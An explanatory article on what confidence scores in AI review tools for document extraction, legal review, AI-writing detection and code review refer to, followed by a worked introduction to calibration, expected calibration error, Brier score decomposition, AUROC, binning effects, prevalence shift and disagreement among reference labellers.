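# Confidence scores in AI review tools: what they measure and how they respond to missing and conflicting evidence

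## What AI review tools do and what their scores refer to

An AI review tool is software that uses a model to judge material against a question or criterion and returns a verdict on each item, which may be an answer, a label or a finding. Lenders use these tools to pull figures out of loan files, law firms to sort documents for lawsuits, universities to look for machine-written passages in essays, and programmers to look for bugs in changed code.

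Many of these tools show an apparent degree of certainty beside the verdict, as a number between 0 and 1, a percentage, a grade, a colour, or a word such as "high". These are all confidence indicators, and a numerical one is called a score. People use scores to decide which verdicts to accept and which to check, and whether that works depends first on what the score refers to. A 0.9 beside a contract clause might refer to the legibility of the scan, the tool's choice of that clause over others, the answer it drew from the clause, or the clause's importance. Makers of review tools have made quite different choices about what their scores refer to.

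### One contract from scan to human check

A company that has just bought a competitor might use an AI review tool to check several thousand contracts at once for whether the customer can end the contract early without giving a reason. One of them might be a scanned supply contract of forty pages.

The tool works on text, so a scanned document must first go through optical character recognition, which turns the image into letters and words. Even a small mistake at this stage can change the answer, as when "30 days" becomes "80 days" or a faint "not" disappears. Some software scores this step separately. For example, Document Intelligence, a service that extracts text and data from business documents, scores every word it transcribes, according to Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*.

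Forty pages may be more than the maker wants to pass to a model for one question, so many tools add a step called retrieval. Software cuts the text into passages, compares each one with the question and keeps the few that match best. Here it might keep the clause headed "Term and termination" and a clause on how to give notice. An amendment on page 38 that removes the right may share hardly any words with the question, and if retrieval leaves it out, the model never receives it. Other tools skip retrieval. Relativity's *Analyzing aiR Review results* says that aiR Review, a product that sorts documents for legal cases, analyses each document individually and returns an error if the text is too long.

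The tool then sends the question and the passages to a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process produces both the verdict "Yes, on 60 days' notice" and any explanation that follows it.

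The tool then attaches a score to its verdict. Users usually set a threshold: they accept verdicts above a certain score without further checks and send the others to a person. Ragsdale, in *Introducing Confidence Scores*, describes this workflow for a mortgage lender that uses document extraction software from LandingAI. The software turns pay stubs, bank statements, tax returns and the signed loan agreement into text and tables, and gives each piece a score. The lender's own system compares every score with 0.95. If all pieces clear the threshold, the application moves on without human review. If any piece falls below it, a reviewer sees only the doubtful spot, perhaps one cell in an income table or an unclear name, and confirms or corrects it. A misread salary with a score of 0.97 would clear the threshold and go unreviewed. Ragsdale offers the workflow as an illustration and gives no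 error counts.

To find out whether a verdict was right, someone must compare it with a label called the reference answer. For the supply contract, this would normally be the answer of a lawyer who has read all forty pages. Relativity keeps aiR Review's predictions in separate fields from the lawyers' own coding of the documents, partly so that users can compare the two. The reference answer can itself be disputed, since two lawyers may disagree on whether a right to leave at each anniversary counts as ending the contract early.

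A score from one stage covers only that stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a tool extracts the text correctly for 98% of contracts, that it retrieves every necessary passage for 95% of those, and that the model answers correctly in 95% of the cases where it has the right text and passages. All three steps then succeed for 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 88%, of the contracts. A few lucky answers after an earlier failure would raise the share of correct verdicts slightly, but a user who mistakes the 98% for the reliability of the legal answer would expect 2 errors in 100 contracts when there would be closer to 12.

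### Two meanings of 0.95

Microsoft defines the score for an extracted field as an estimated probability that the prediction is correct, so a score of 0.95 means the prediction is likely correct 19 times out of 20. It suggests using the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or flag it for human review. The definition is strong and useful because it commits Microsoft to a frequency that anyone with enough documents can check. A company would still have to measure whether the fields scored 0.95 in its own contracts are correct 19 times out of 20.

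The same product reports several scores, which refer to different things. A word score refers to the transcription of that word. For custom models, which customers train on their own forms, Microsoft describes the field score as the model's confidence in the position of the value. The field "notice period" could therefore score 0.97 because the software has found the right place on the page, while the word "30" in that place scores 0.6 because the ink has faded. Microsoft advises users to look at both scores and combine them, but gives no formula. Since the version of the service dated 30 November 2024, the field score for custom models has included the word scores, so it measures somewhat different things before and after that date. There is also a score for document type, which indicates how closely a document resembles those in the training set. The 19-in-20 reading hardly fits this score,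 because resemblance is a matter of degree and can't be counted as right or wrong.

In tables, a score depends heavily on how much of the table it covers. Document Intelligence scores cells, rows and whole tables separately, and Microsoft notes that a correct cell can have a high score in a row with a low one. A row has more chances for error than a single cell. If each row of a price schedule has ten cells, and each cell independently has a 0.95 chance of being right, the chance that the whole row is right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. Real errors tend to cluster, because one smudge can spoil several neighbouring cells, so the true chance is probably somewhat higher. An empty cell also gets a score, for the prediction that it has no value.

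Document Intelligence also reports an "accuracy score", which users can easily confuse with the confidence score. The accuracy score describes a custom model as a whole. The service estimates it during training by using different combinations of the training documents to predict the labelled values. Microsoft recommends aiming for at least 80%, or close to 100% for financial or medical records. A model with 92% accuracy can return a confidence of 0.4 on a particular contract, and Microsoft takes this combination to suggest that the contract looks different from the training documents.

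LandingAI's scores also range from 0 to 1 but have a different meaning. Ragsdale writes that the score "is not a probability of correctness", so a value of 0.80 does not imply an 80% chance that the output is right. It only means that the output is less certain than one scored 0.95. A reviewer with time to check two hundred values can use this ranking to start with the most doubtful, but can't use it to predict how many errors remain. If a lender accepts 10,000 values that all score exactly 0.95, it should expect about 500 mistakes under Microsoft's definition. Under LandingAI's definition, there could be 20 or 2,000, and the lender would have to count the mistakes to find out.

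LandingAI also recommends 0.95 as a starting threshold and uses it internally to evaluate extraction quality. Its demonstration page highlights in yellow anything that scores 0.95 or lower. LandingAI attaches no error rate to this cut-off, whereas the other maker's 0.95 means an error rate of 1 in 20. A firm that switches between the products and keeps its threshold has therefore changed its rule for accepting documents, probably without noticing.

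Ragsdale also recommends storing the scores for compliance. A company could then tell a regulator that it accepted a value because the model returned it with high confidence, and that a person looked at the values below the threshold. This record documents the procedure. But if the scores only rank values, the company needs its own error counts to tell the regulator how many of the accepted values are wrong.

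Both products score extraction. A score of 0.99 for the sentence "Either party may terminate on 60 days' notice" reflects confidence that those exact words appear on the page, not whether an amendment later removed them.

### Scores that describe the material

Relativity's aiR Review comes closer to the legal question, because it assesses what a document means for a case. It grades each document from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the tool found direct, strong evidence that the content relates to the issue, a 3 means relevant, a 2 means borderline, and a 1 means that it found no such evidence. The grade measures the document's predicted relevance, not the certainty of the verdict. An email about a staff lunch may be clearly irrelevant and so receive a 1, but someone who took the grades for confidence would misread that 1 as a sign that the tool was unsure.

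The middle of the scale is harder to interpret. Relativity describes grade 2 as content that "might relate" to the case. That wording fits an email that certainly mentions the disputed contract, but only in passing. It also fits an email about "the deal we discussed", whose link to the case is unknown and which could turn out to be the central document or irrelevant. A lawyer would want to investigate the second email further, but the grade doesn't distinguish the two. A text field called "aiR Consideration" is probably more informative about uncertainty than the grade, because in it the model has to output arguments against its own prediction and name assumptions or further facts that could reverse it.

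In versions of the tool before 2026-04-14, a score of 0 meant junk, such as system files or random characters. From that version on, it also covers documents that the tool predicts to be "highly not relevant", so anyone comparing zeros across two jobs has to check which version each job used. Documents that the tool could not properly analyse, including those with no usable text, get a -1, which is an error code and should be left out of averages. The tool also replaces a document's original score with -1 when it cannot match a quotation in the model's output to the document's text.

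Relativity also warns that grades vary between runs on identical inputs, typically by one level, and that large jumps are rare. If a team reads only documents graded 2 or higher, a shift from 1 to 2 determines whether anyone opens the document.

According to Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view*, the percentage in its AI writing detector is the share of a submission's qualifying text that the company's model classes as AI-generated. A teacher who sees 60% next to an essay may make a more serious mistake and read it as a 60% chance that the student used a chatbot. Qualifying text means prose sentences in the paragraphs of a longer piece of writing, which excludes poetry, scripts, code, bullet points, tables and annotated bibliographies. If 1,200 words of a 2,000-word lab report are in ordinary paragraphs and the rest are in tables and lists, a result of 50% refers to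 about 600 words, or 30% of the report.

A higher percentage means that the model classed more of the text as AI-generated, not necessarily that the classification is more reliable. Turnitin's own tests found more false positives at low percentages, meaning human writing that the model took for machine writing. For results from 1% to 19%, the tool therefore shows an asterisk instead of a number and highlights nothing, though reports from before 8 July 2024 may still show the figure. The asterisk is the part of the display that refers to reliability. Percentages of 20% or more measure quantity, and 100% means that the model classed every qualifying sentence as AI-generated. Turnitin states that the model can misclassify both human and machine text, and that a school should not take action against a student based on the score alone. Whether the student broke a rule also depends on the school's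 rules, which the detector does not take into account.

### A confidence scale for code review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a plugin that reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a team reviews before adopting. The plugin starts several agents, each a run of the model with its own task. For instance, one looks for obvious bugs in the changed lines, and another checks the change against the project's written guidelines. Each finding then receives a score from 0 to 100, and the plugin drops every finding below 80. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the plugin's entry in the company's directory, still described this scale and default threshold in late November 2026.

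The directory entry does not print the wording of the scale. A short form stands in the plugin's manual, Boris Cherny's *Code Review Plugin*, where 50 means "real but minor" and 75 "real and important". A longer form is in a third party's copy of the instructions, Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill code-review*. Anthropic may have revised the wording since someone made that copy, but its scale and cut-off match those in the directory. Separating what the longer form requires about certainty from what it requires about importance gives this picture:

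| Score | Is the finding real? | How much does it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | False positive, or a bug that was there before the change | No requirement |
| 25 | Possibly; the agent could not verify it | If it is a matter of style, the guidelines do not mention it |
| 50 | Yes; the agent verified it | Perhaps a nitpick or a rare event; not very important within this change |
| 75 | Very likely; the agent checked twice | Very important for how the code works, or the guidelines name it |
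| 100 | Definitely; the evidence confirms it | It will happen frequently |

Certainty and importance do not rise together on this scale. At 50 the agent has verified that the issue is real, while at 75 the issue is "very likely" real, so the higher score reflects greater importance and, if anything, less certainty. A misspelt word in an error message is hard to score because it is clearly a mistake, which points to 100, but it hardly matters, which points to 50 or less. A possible loss of customer data that the agent could not confirm belongs at 25, so the plugin drops it, although many programmers would want to know about it. A bug that existed before the change gets a 0, even if it is certainly real.

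The cut-off lies between two of the five described levels, so an agent that used only those levels would pass only findings scored 100, and a "highly confident" finding about an important bug would go unreported. Agents may return numbers in between, but the model must then decide what raises a finding from 75 to 80. It is also not obvious whose confidence the number expresses, because in the copied instructions agents running on Claude Sonnet look for the problems and separate agents running on Haiku, a smaller model, assign the scores.

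Combining certainty and importance in one score is defensible as a rule for deciding which comments to post. Every comment on a pull request takes some of the author's attention, and its value depends on both the chance that it is right and the harm it prevents. A filter that uses both may well select better comments than one that uses only certainty. However, the name "confidence" encourages people to read an 80 as an 80% chance of a real bug, which is a mistake. Cherny tells users that issues at 80 and above "are usually correct", which is a claim about frequency, but the scale provides no basis for turning "usually" into a number.

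A later Anthropic product separates whether a finding is real from how serious it is. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) introduced a managed review service for business customers in March 2026. The service is separate from the plugin, and its documentation, Anthropic's *Code Review*, describes no numerical score. Agents look for problems, a verification step checks each candidate against the code's behaviour, and the findings that pass are labelled by severity. The August 2026 version of the documentation lists three labels: "Important" for a bug that the team should fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that the change did not introduce. Under this system, the misspelt error message would be labelled "Nit", and the old bug, which the plugin would have scored 0, would be labelled "Pre-existing".

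The tool now uses certainty to filter findings and no longer shows the user a figure for it. Each finding does come with an expandable explanation of how the model verified the problem. A related command, for reviews that programmers run on their own machines, has an effort setting that trades coverage for confidence across the whole review. In August, the documentation described both "low" and "medium" as returning only the highest-confidence findings. By late October, Anthropic described only "low" that way and grouped "medium" with the broader settings.

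### Three questions to ask of any indicator

To understand what an indicator refers to, a reader mostly needs to know what event the number is about, what counts as correct, and which set of cases someone could use to check it. A label such as "confidence", "accuracy" or "score" is not enough to establish this.

A user can identify the event a score refers to by trying to complete the sentence "0.9 is the probability that ...". For Microsoft's field score, the ending is "this extracted value is right". The sentence has no sensible ending for Turnitin's percentage, which measures a quantity of text. If the documentation doesn't give a user enough information to complete the sentence, the score may still rank cases, but the user should not claim that it does more.

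The second question requires a reference answer and a rule for comparing the verdict with it. This is easy for a transcribed word. For the supply contract, someone has to decide whether a "yes" counts as correct if the tool cites the wrong clause in support. In code review, Anthropic's managed service lets each team redefine "Important", so the same label can be right in one project and wrong in another. For Turnitin, the reference answer is the true origin of each sentence. Testers can know this for texts they have collected themselves, but a teacher with a suspicious essay usually cannot, so the result can be hardest to check when someone wants to act on it.

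The verdict on a single contract is either right or wrong, so it cannot show that 0.9 was the correct score. Scores can be tested over a group of verdicts, because if they are calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts scored 0.9 should be correct. The result depends heavily on which verdicts are in the group.

| Indicator | What it is about | What would count as correct | Cases for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
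| Microsoft, field score | The extracted value is right | A person reads the same value on the page | Fields with similar scores in the user's own type of document |
| LandingAI, extraction score | The order of certainty among extracted pieces | A person reads the same content on the page | Pieces across the whole range of scores |
| Relativity, aiR grade | How strongly a document relates to an issue | A lawyer's grade under the same criteria | Documents from one case, under one version of the tool |
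| Turnitin, percentage | The share of qualifying prose classed as AI-generated | The known origin of each sentence | Long-form English prose by known authors |
| Anthropic, plugin score | A finding is real, new and worth a comment | Developers' judgement on all of these | Findings on both sides of 80 |

Microsoft cautions that documents that look alike to people can still appear dissimilar to a model, and that accuracy figures become inconsistent when documents differ from those used in training. Scores that are reliable for clean digital invoices may therefore be unreliable for old faxed leases. A review threshold can also make the checked contracts unrepresentative. If a company's lawyers read only the contracts that scored below 0.95, the company has no reference answers for the ones it accepted. To learn how often accepted verdicts are wrong, it has to have someone read a random sample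 of those contracts too.

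## When a score is a probability of being correct

Suppose the company with the supply contracts draws a random sample of 1,000 verdicts, including some that it had accepted without a check, and pays lawyers to read every contract in the sample. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the tool only ever returns three scores. With made-up figures, the result might look like this:

| Score | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct | Score minus share correct |
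|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All (average 0.835) | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 | 0.055 |

### Calibration belongs to a set of verdicts

A tool is calibrated if, for every score p that it returns, a fraction p of the verdicts with that score are correct. In symbols:

P(correct | score = p) = p

The bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a verdict is correct given that its score is p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this equation to define perfect calibration. In the company's sample, the verdicts at 0.60 meet this standard. The others are overconfident, meaning their scores are higher than their accuracy.

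Even a perfectly calibrated tool's accuracy in a sample would rarely match its scores exactly. If each of 500 verdicts independently had a 0.95 chance of being correct, the number of correct verdicts would vary around 475 with a standard deviation of about 5. The observed 450 is about five standard deviations below that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If 18 of only 20 verdicts were correct, the share would also be 0.90, but chance could easily explain the shortfall.

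*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) defines calibration for "a set of predictions", and the term has no meaning for a single verdict. Two calibrated tools can therefore give the same verdict different scores. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of two calibrated weather forecasters, one of whom might put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the other at 30%. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because each number is an average over a different group of days.

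The same can happen with contracts. Suppose a tool reviews 100 contracts, half of them clean scans and half faded, and answers correctly for 48 of the clean ones and 32 of the faded ones. If it scores every verdict at 0.80, it is calibrated, since 80 are correct. A version that accounts for scan quality and gives 0.96 to clean contracts and 0.64 to faded ones is also calibrated. A verdict on a faded contract therefore gets 0.80 from one version and 0.64 from the other, and neither score is wrong. The second version is more useful, but it is no better calibrated.

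Calibration is still useful because it lets people take scores at face value when making decisions. Gopalan and Hu prove that someone who knows only a calibrated predictor's scores can do no better than treat them as true probabilities, whatever the stakes. Suppose a lawyer's check costs $4 and always catches an error, while an uncaught error costs $50. Checking saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 8%. At a score of 0.95, the company would expect 5% errors and skip the check. But 10% of these verdicts are wrong, so skipping 500 checks saves $2,000 and lets through errors that cost $2,500.

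### Expected calibration error

Naeini and colleagues introduced the expected calibration error (ECE), a single number for the size of the mismatch. They sort the predictions into ten groups, called bins, by predicted value. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Their version measures calibration for the probability of one particular outcome. Guo and colleagues adapted it to the probability that a model's chosen answer is correct, and this version fits most verdicts.

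The company's three scores can serve as the bins:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055

On average, then, the scores differ from the observed accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, since a tool whose scores were too low by the same amounts would have the same ECE. It also doesn't show where the error is. For that, Naeini and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. A company that accepts only verdicts scored 0.95 should look at that group directly, because it contains 50 errors when the score implied 25.

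Gopalan and Hu show that if a decision's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average loss from taking scores at face value is at most twice the ECE. For the company, whose worst outcome costs $50, the bound is $5.50 per verdict. The actual loss in the example was 50 cents, so the bound can be very loose.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The older measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to grade forecasters at the US Weather Bureau without tempting them to "hedge" by forecasting something other than what they believed. He averaged the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. He added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. The version common today counts each yes-or-no event once, so its scores are half of his.

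For the company, the outcome is 1 if a verdict is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct verdict at 0.95 adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total, and an incorrect one adds 0.95², or 0.9025, which is 361 times as much. Together, the 500 verdicts at 0.95 add 450 × 0.0025 + 50 × 0.9025 = 46.25. The verdicts at 0.80 add 66 and those at 0.60 add 48. Dividing the total of 160.25 by 1,000 verdicts gives a Brier score of 0.16025, and lower scores are better.

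A little algebra shows why exaggeration doesn't pay. If a verdict has a chance q of being correct and the tool reports p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on the reported probability p, and it is zero when p equals q. If q is 0.70, reporting 0.70 gives an expected error of 0.21, while reporting 0.95 raises it to 0.2725. Statisticians call a measure a proper scoring rule when reporting q minimizes the expected error.

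The same equation also leads to the decomposition. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. With the shares from the company's sample, they are:

Reliability = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.70)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.60)² = 0.00425

Resolution = 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.78)² + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.78)² + 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.78)² = 0.0156

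Uncertainty = 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716

Brier score = 0.00425 − 0.0156 + 0.1716 = 0.16025

Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration, so 0 is the best value. Resolution is a credit for separating verdicts into groups with different accuracy, and would be 0 if all three groups were 78% correct. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is greatest when half the verdicts are correct.

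Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains each part more intuitively, as a comparison between Brier scores. Replacing the company's three scores with the observed shares, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, lowers the Brier score to 0.156, and the improvement of 0.00425 is the reliability term. Giving every verdict the overall average, 0.78, produces a Brier score of 0.1716, which is the uncertainty term. The resolution term is the difference between 0.1716 and 0.156, which is the improvement from using three well-calibrated groups instead of one average.

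Siegert also warns that the overall average is often a poor benchmark. If the company already knows that the tool is less accurate on scanned contracts than on digital ones, it could use the accuracy rate for each type as a forecast. The scores are then useful only if they predict correctness better than that forecast does.

The split is useful because its parts have different remedies. Zhu and Ebert, in teaching material on weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. For the company, a perfect correction would remove only 0.00425 of the Brier score, less than 3% of it. The rest remains because the confidence scores separate correct from incorrect verdicts rather weakly. Perfect separation would give a resolution of 0.1716, and the tool reaches about 9% of that. Still, the small reliability term should not reassure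 anyone too much, because squaring makes a gap of 0.05 look tiny, and this gap doubled the errors among the accepted verdicts.

Brier scores from different collections are hard to compare because of the uncertainty term. A tool that is right 99% of the time and always reports 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.0099, far better than the company's 0.16025, but its constant confidence score doesn't help anyone find the errors.

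### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, and it does not depend on the scores. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half.

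The company's sample has 780 correct and 220 incorrect verdicts. Pairing each correct verdict with each incorrect one gives 171,600 pairs. The correct verdict has the higher score in 93,300 of them and the same score in 51,000. Counting half the ties gives 118,800 out of 171,600, an AUROC of about 0.69. Chance would give 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so relabelling 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 as 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 would leave it at 0.69 but ruin the calibration. LandingAI's scores are meant to provide only such an order.

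The differences are easiest to see if the 1,000 verdicts stay the same and only the scores change:

| Scores for the same verdicts | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, as in the sample | 78% | 0.055 | 0.69 | 0.160 |
| 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the observed shares | 78% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.156 |
| 0.78 for every verdict | 78% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.172 |
| 1.00 for each correct verdict, 0.99 for each incorrect one | 78% | 0.218 | 1.00 | 0.216 |

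If 78% of a tool's answers are correct, reporting 0.78 for every answer makes it perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer can't use those scores to decide which contract to open first. Weather forecasters have long known this problem. Bröcker (2008) observes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that reliable forecasts are not hard to produce if nobody demands that they be informative. The constant score does better than the original scores on the ECE but worse on the Brier score, which gives credit for the separation between groups.

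The last row shows the opposite case. The tool reports 0.99 for verdicts that are always wrong, so its scores are terrible as probabilities, but a threshold between 0.99 and 1.00 would catch every error. A high AUROC in a vendor's advertising is therefore not evidence that 0.99 means a 99% chance of being correct, nor is a low ECE evidence that the score can be used to find mistakes.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee good confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and a human volunteer. The most accurate model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. The volunteer answered 70.5% correctly but had nearly the same Brier score, 0.105, presumably because the volunteer was better at judging which answers were doubtful.

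### How bins and subgroups hide errors

The company could calculate its ECE without choosing bins because the tool used only three scores. Many tools return values such as 0.9137, so almost every verdict has a different score. Someone then has to choose how to group the scores into bins, and the ECE depends on that choice.

If a bin is too wide, overconfidence and underconfidence within it can cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes in its definition of the binned estimate. Suppose 160 of the 200 verdicts at 0.60 in the company's sample were correct instead of 120, so that this group is underconfident by 0.20. With ten bins of equal width, the three scores fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.095. With two bins, all three fall into the upper one, where the average score is 0.835 and the accuracy is 0.82, so the ECE drops to 0.015 even though the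 tool and its verdicts are the same. Because of this cancellation, a fixed set of bins gives only a lower bound on the true calibration error, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) explains.

That bound holds with unlimited data. In a finite sample, very narrow bins cause the opposite problem, an overestimate of the calibration error. A bin with ten verdicts, all scored 0.95, can have an accuracy of 0.9 or 1.0 but not 0.95, so the calculation finds a gap of at least 0.05 even if the tool is perfectly calibrated. The same work concludes that no number of bins is the best default for every setting.

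The number of bins can have a moderate effect on the expected calibration error (ECE). *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence levels that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote beside its answers to a large multiple-choice exam. The ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between ten and twenty bins. The model used a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, for most answers, so a small shift in a bin's edge could move a large block of answers into another bin.

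Gopalan and Hu describe a more extreme case, in which a tool gets 500 verdicts right and 500 wrong and scores them all 0.5. Its ECE is 0. If the scores of the correct verdicts rise to 0.501 and those of the incorrect ones fall to 0.499, the ECE without bins jumps to 0.499, because the verdicts at 0.501 are always correct and those at 0.499 never are. With an odd number of equal-width bins, the middle bin contains both scores and the ECE is still 0. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the scores and the ECE is 0.499. The same change in scores lowers the Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.249.

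Real tools are unlikely to behave like this, but Gopalan and Hu take the example as a sign of a deeper fault in the measure and discuss alternatives that change gradually when scores do. Any replacement has limits, too. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, no estimator is guaranteed to approach the right value without some assumption about the data. An ECE of 0.03 therefore means little without the bins and the number of verdicts. The Brier score needs no bins, but its decomposition does when scores are continuous, and Siegert shows that the three parts may then not add up exactly to the score.

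Better bins don't reveal errors that cancel out between subgroups with the same score. In the original sample, 120 of the 200 verdicts at 0.60 were correct, which matches the score. But those verdicts might consist of 100 on typed contracts, 80 of them correct, and 100 on contracts with handwritten changes, 40 of them correct. The score would then be 20 points too low for the typed contracts and 20 points too high for the others, and the pooled gap would still be zero. A department that handles only contracts with handwritten changes would find 40% of the verdicts correct where it expected 60%.

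Medicine has the same difficulty. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* tests a tissue-image classifier on data from several centres. It calculates the calibration error separately for each held-out group of images and averages the results, because pooling groups with different cancer rates would let overestimates offset underestimates. Gopalan and Hu discuss a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within each of many subgroups. Someone still has to choose the subgroups, and small ones may contain too few verdicts for a meaningful check.

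### Why calibration fails to transfer

A company might test a tool carefully on one collection of documents and then use it on another. If relevant documents are much rarer in the second collection, the scores can become badly wrong, even though the tool tells relevant documents from irrelevant ones as well as before.

The score in this example is the probability that a document is relevant. At a score of 0.80, the verdict is "relevant". At 0.10, it is "not relevant", which has a 0.90 chance of being correct. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a first collection, where 30% of the documents are relevant, and that only 3% are relevant in the second. Both percentages are realistic. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) reports that the share of relevant documents ranges from below 1% to 35% in collections for systematic reviews, which gather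 all the research on a question.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. In the first collection, the odds that a document is relevant are 0.30/0.70, or 3/7, before reading it. A score of 0.80 means the odds are 0.80/0.20, or 4, after reading it. The likelihood ratio is the odds after reading divided by the odds before, so it must be 4 ÷ (3/7) = 28/3, or about 9.3.

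In the second collection, the odds before reading are 0.03/0.97, or 3/97. If the evidence has the same likelihood ratio as before, the odds after reading are 3/97 × 28/3 = 28/97. This is a probability of 28/(28 + 97) = 0.224, so a document that the tool scores at 0.80 has about a 22% chance of being relevant.

Counting documents gives the same result. Suppose each collection holds 10,000 documents, and the evidence behind the 0.80 appears in 28% of relevant documents and 3% of irrelevant ones. In the first collection, 840 relevant and 210 irrelevant documents contain that evidence, so 80% of the 1,050 are relevant. In the second, 84 relevant and 291 irrelevant documents contain it, so 22.4% of the 375 are relevant. The tool is just as good at passing over an irrelevant document in the second collection, but that collection has many more irrelevant documents for each relevant one.

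Negative verdicts also become more reliable. A document with a score of 0.10 has less than a 1% chance of being relevant in the second collection, so the verdict "not relevant" is right more than 99% of the time instead of 90%. If the scores of relevant documents and the scores of irrelevant documents are each distributed as before, discrimination is unchanged too. A relevant document still outranks an irrelevant one as often as it did, so the AUROC stays the same, and a company that monitors only the AUROC would not detect the problem.

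Researchers call this change prior probability shift or label shift. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that it also arises when developers deliberately over-represent a rare class in the training data. In tests on medical images, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that calibration error generally grew with the difference between the two prevalences.

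When the new prevalence is known, the scores can be corrected by adding the same constant to the log odds of each one. Calzone's *Prevalence adjustment*, part of the manual for a software package that measures calibration, shows how. If the prevalence is known only roughly, a buyer can still ask how the tool performs across the plausible range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes this for medicine, using measures that average the losses from errors over a limited range of prevalences.

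The calculation assumes that the likelihood ratio stays the same, which can easily be false in document review. If lawyers have already used search terms to narrow down the second collection, the irrelevant documents that remain will share words and subjects with the relevant ones. Evidence that was 9.3 times as common in relevant documents as in irrelevant ones might now be only 3 times as common, and the chance of relevance at a score of 0.80 would fall to about 8%. Adjusting for prevalence alone would not reveal this drop, so the company would have to check a sample from the new collection.

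### When expert reviewers disagree

All of these measures treat the reference answers as the truth. The FDA, the US medical device regulator and publisher of Calzone, cautions that incorrect labels can make calibration results misleading. The effect can be large at high scores. Suppose the company's verdicts at 0.95 are 95% correct, the question has a yes-or-no answer, and the lawyers give the wrong reference answer in 5% of cases, independently of the tool's errors. The tool and the lawyers would then agree in 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%, of cases. This is close to the 90% in the sample, so the lawyers' mistakes might account for all of the apparent overconfidence in this group. The same error rate doesn't fully explain the gap at 0.80, where it would reduce agreement to 77%, but the lawyers agreed with only 70% of the verdicts.

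When the tool and the lawyer make the same error, however, the tool looks more accurate than it is. If both miss the amendment on page 38, for example, the tool's wrong verdict counts as correct.

Careful lawyers may also disagree without either being mistaken, as with the right to leave at each anniversary. Suppose a tool answers "yes" for 100 such clauses, and 70% of qualified lawyers would agree with it on each one. If the reference answer is the majority opinion, all 100 verdicts are correct and the calibrated score is 1.00. If it is the opinion of one lawyer picked at random, about 70 are correct and the calibrated score is 0.70. A court could later side with either group, and the share of lawyers in each group doesn't determine how often it would agree with them.

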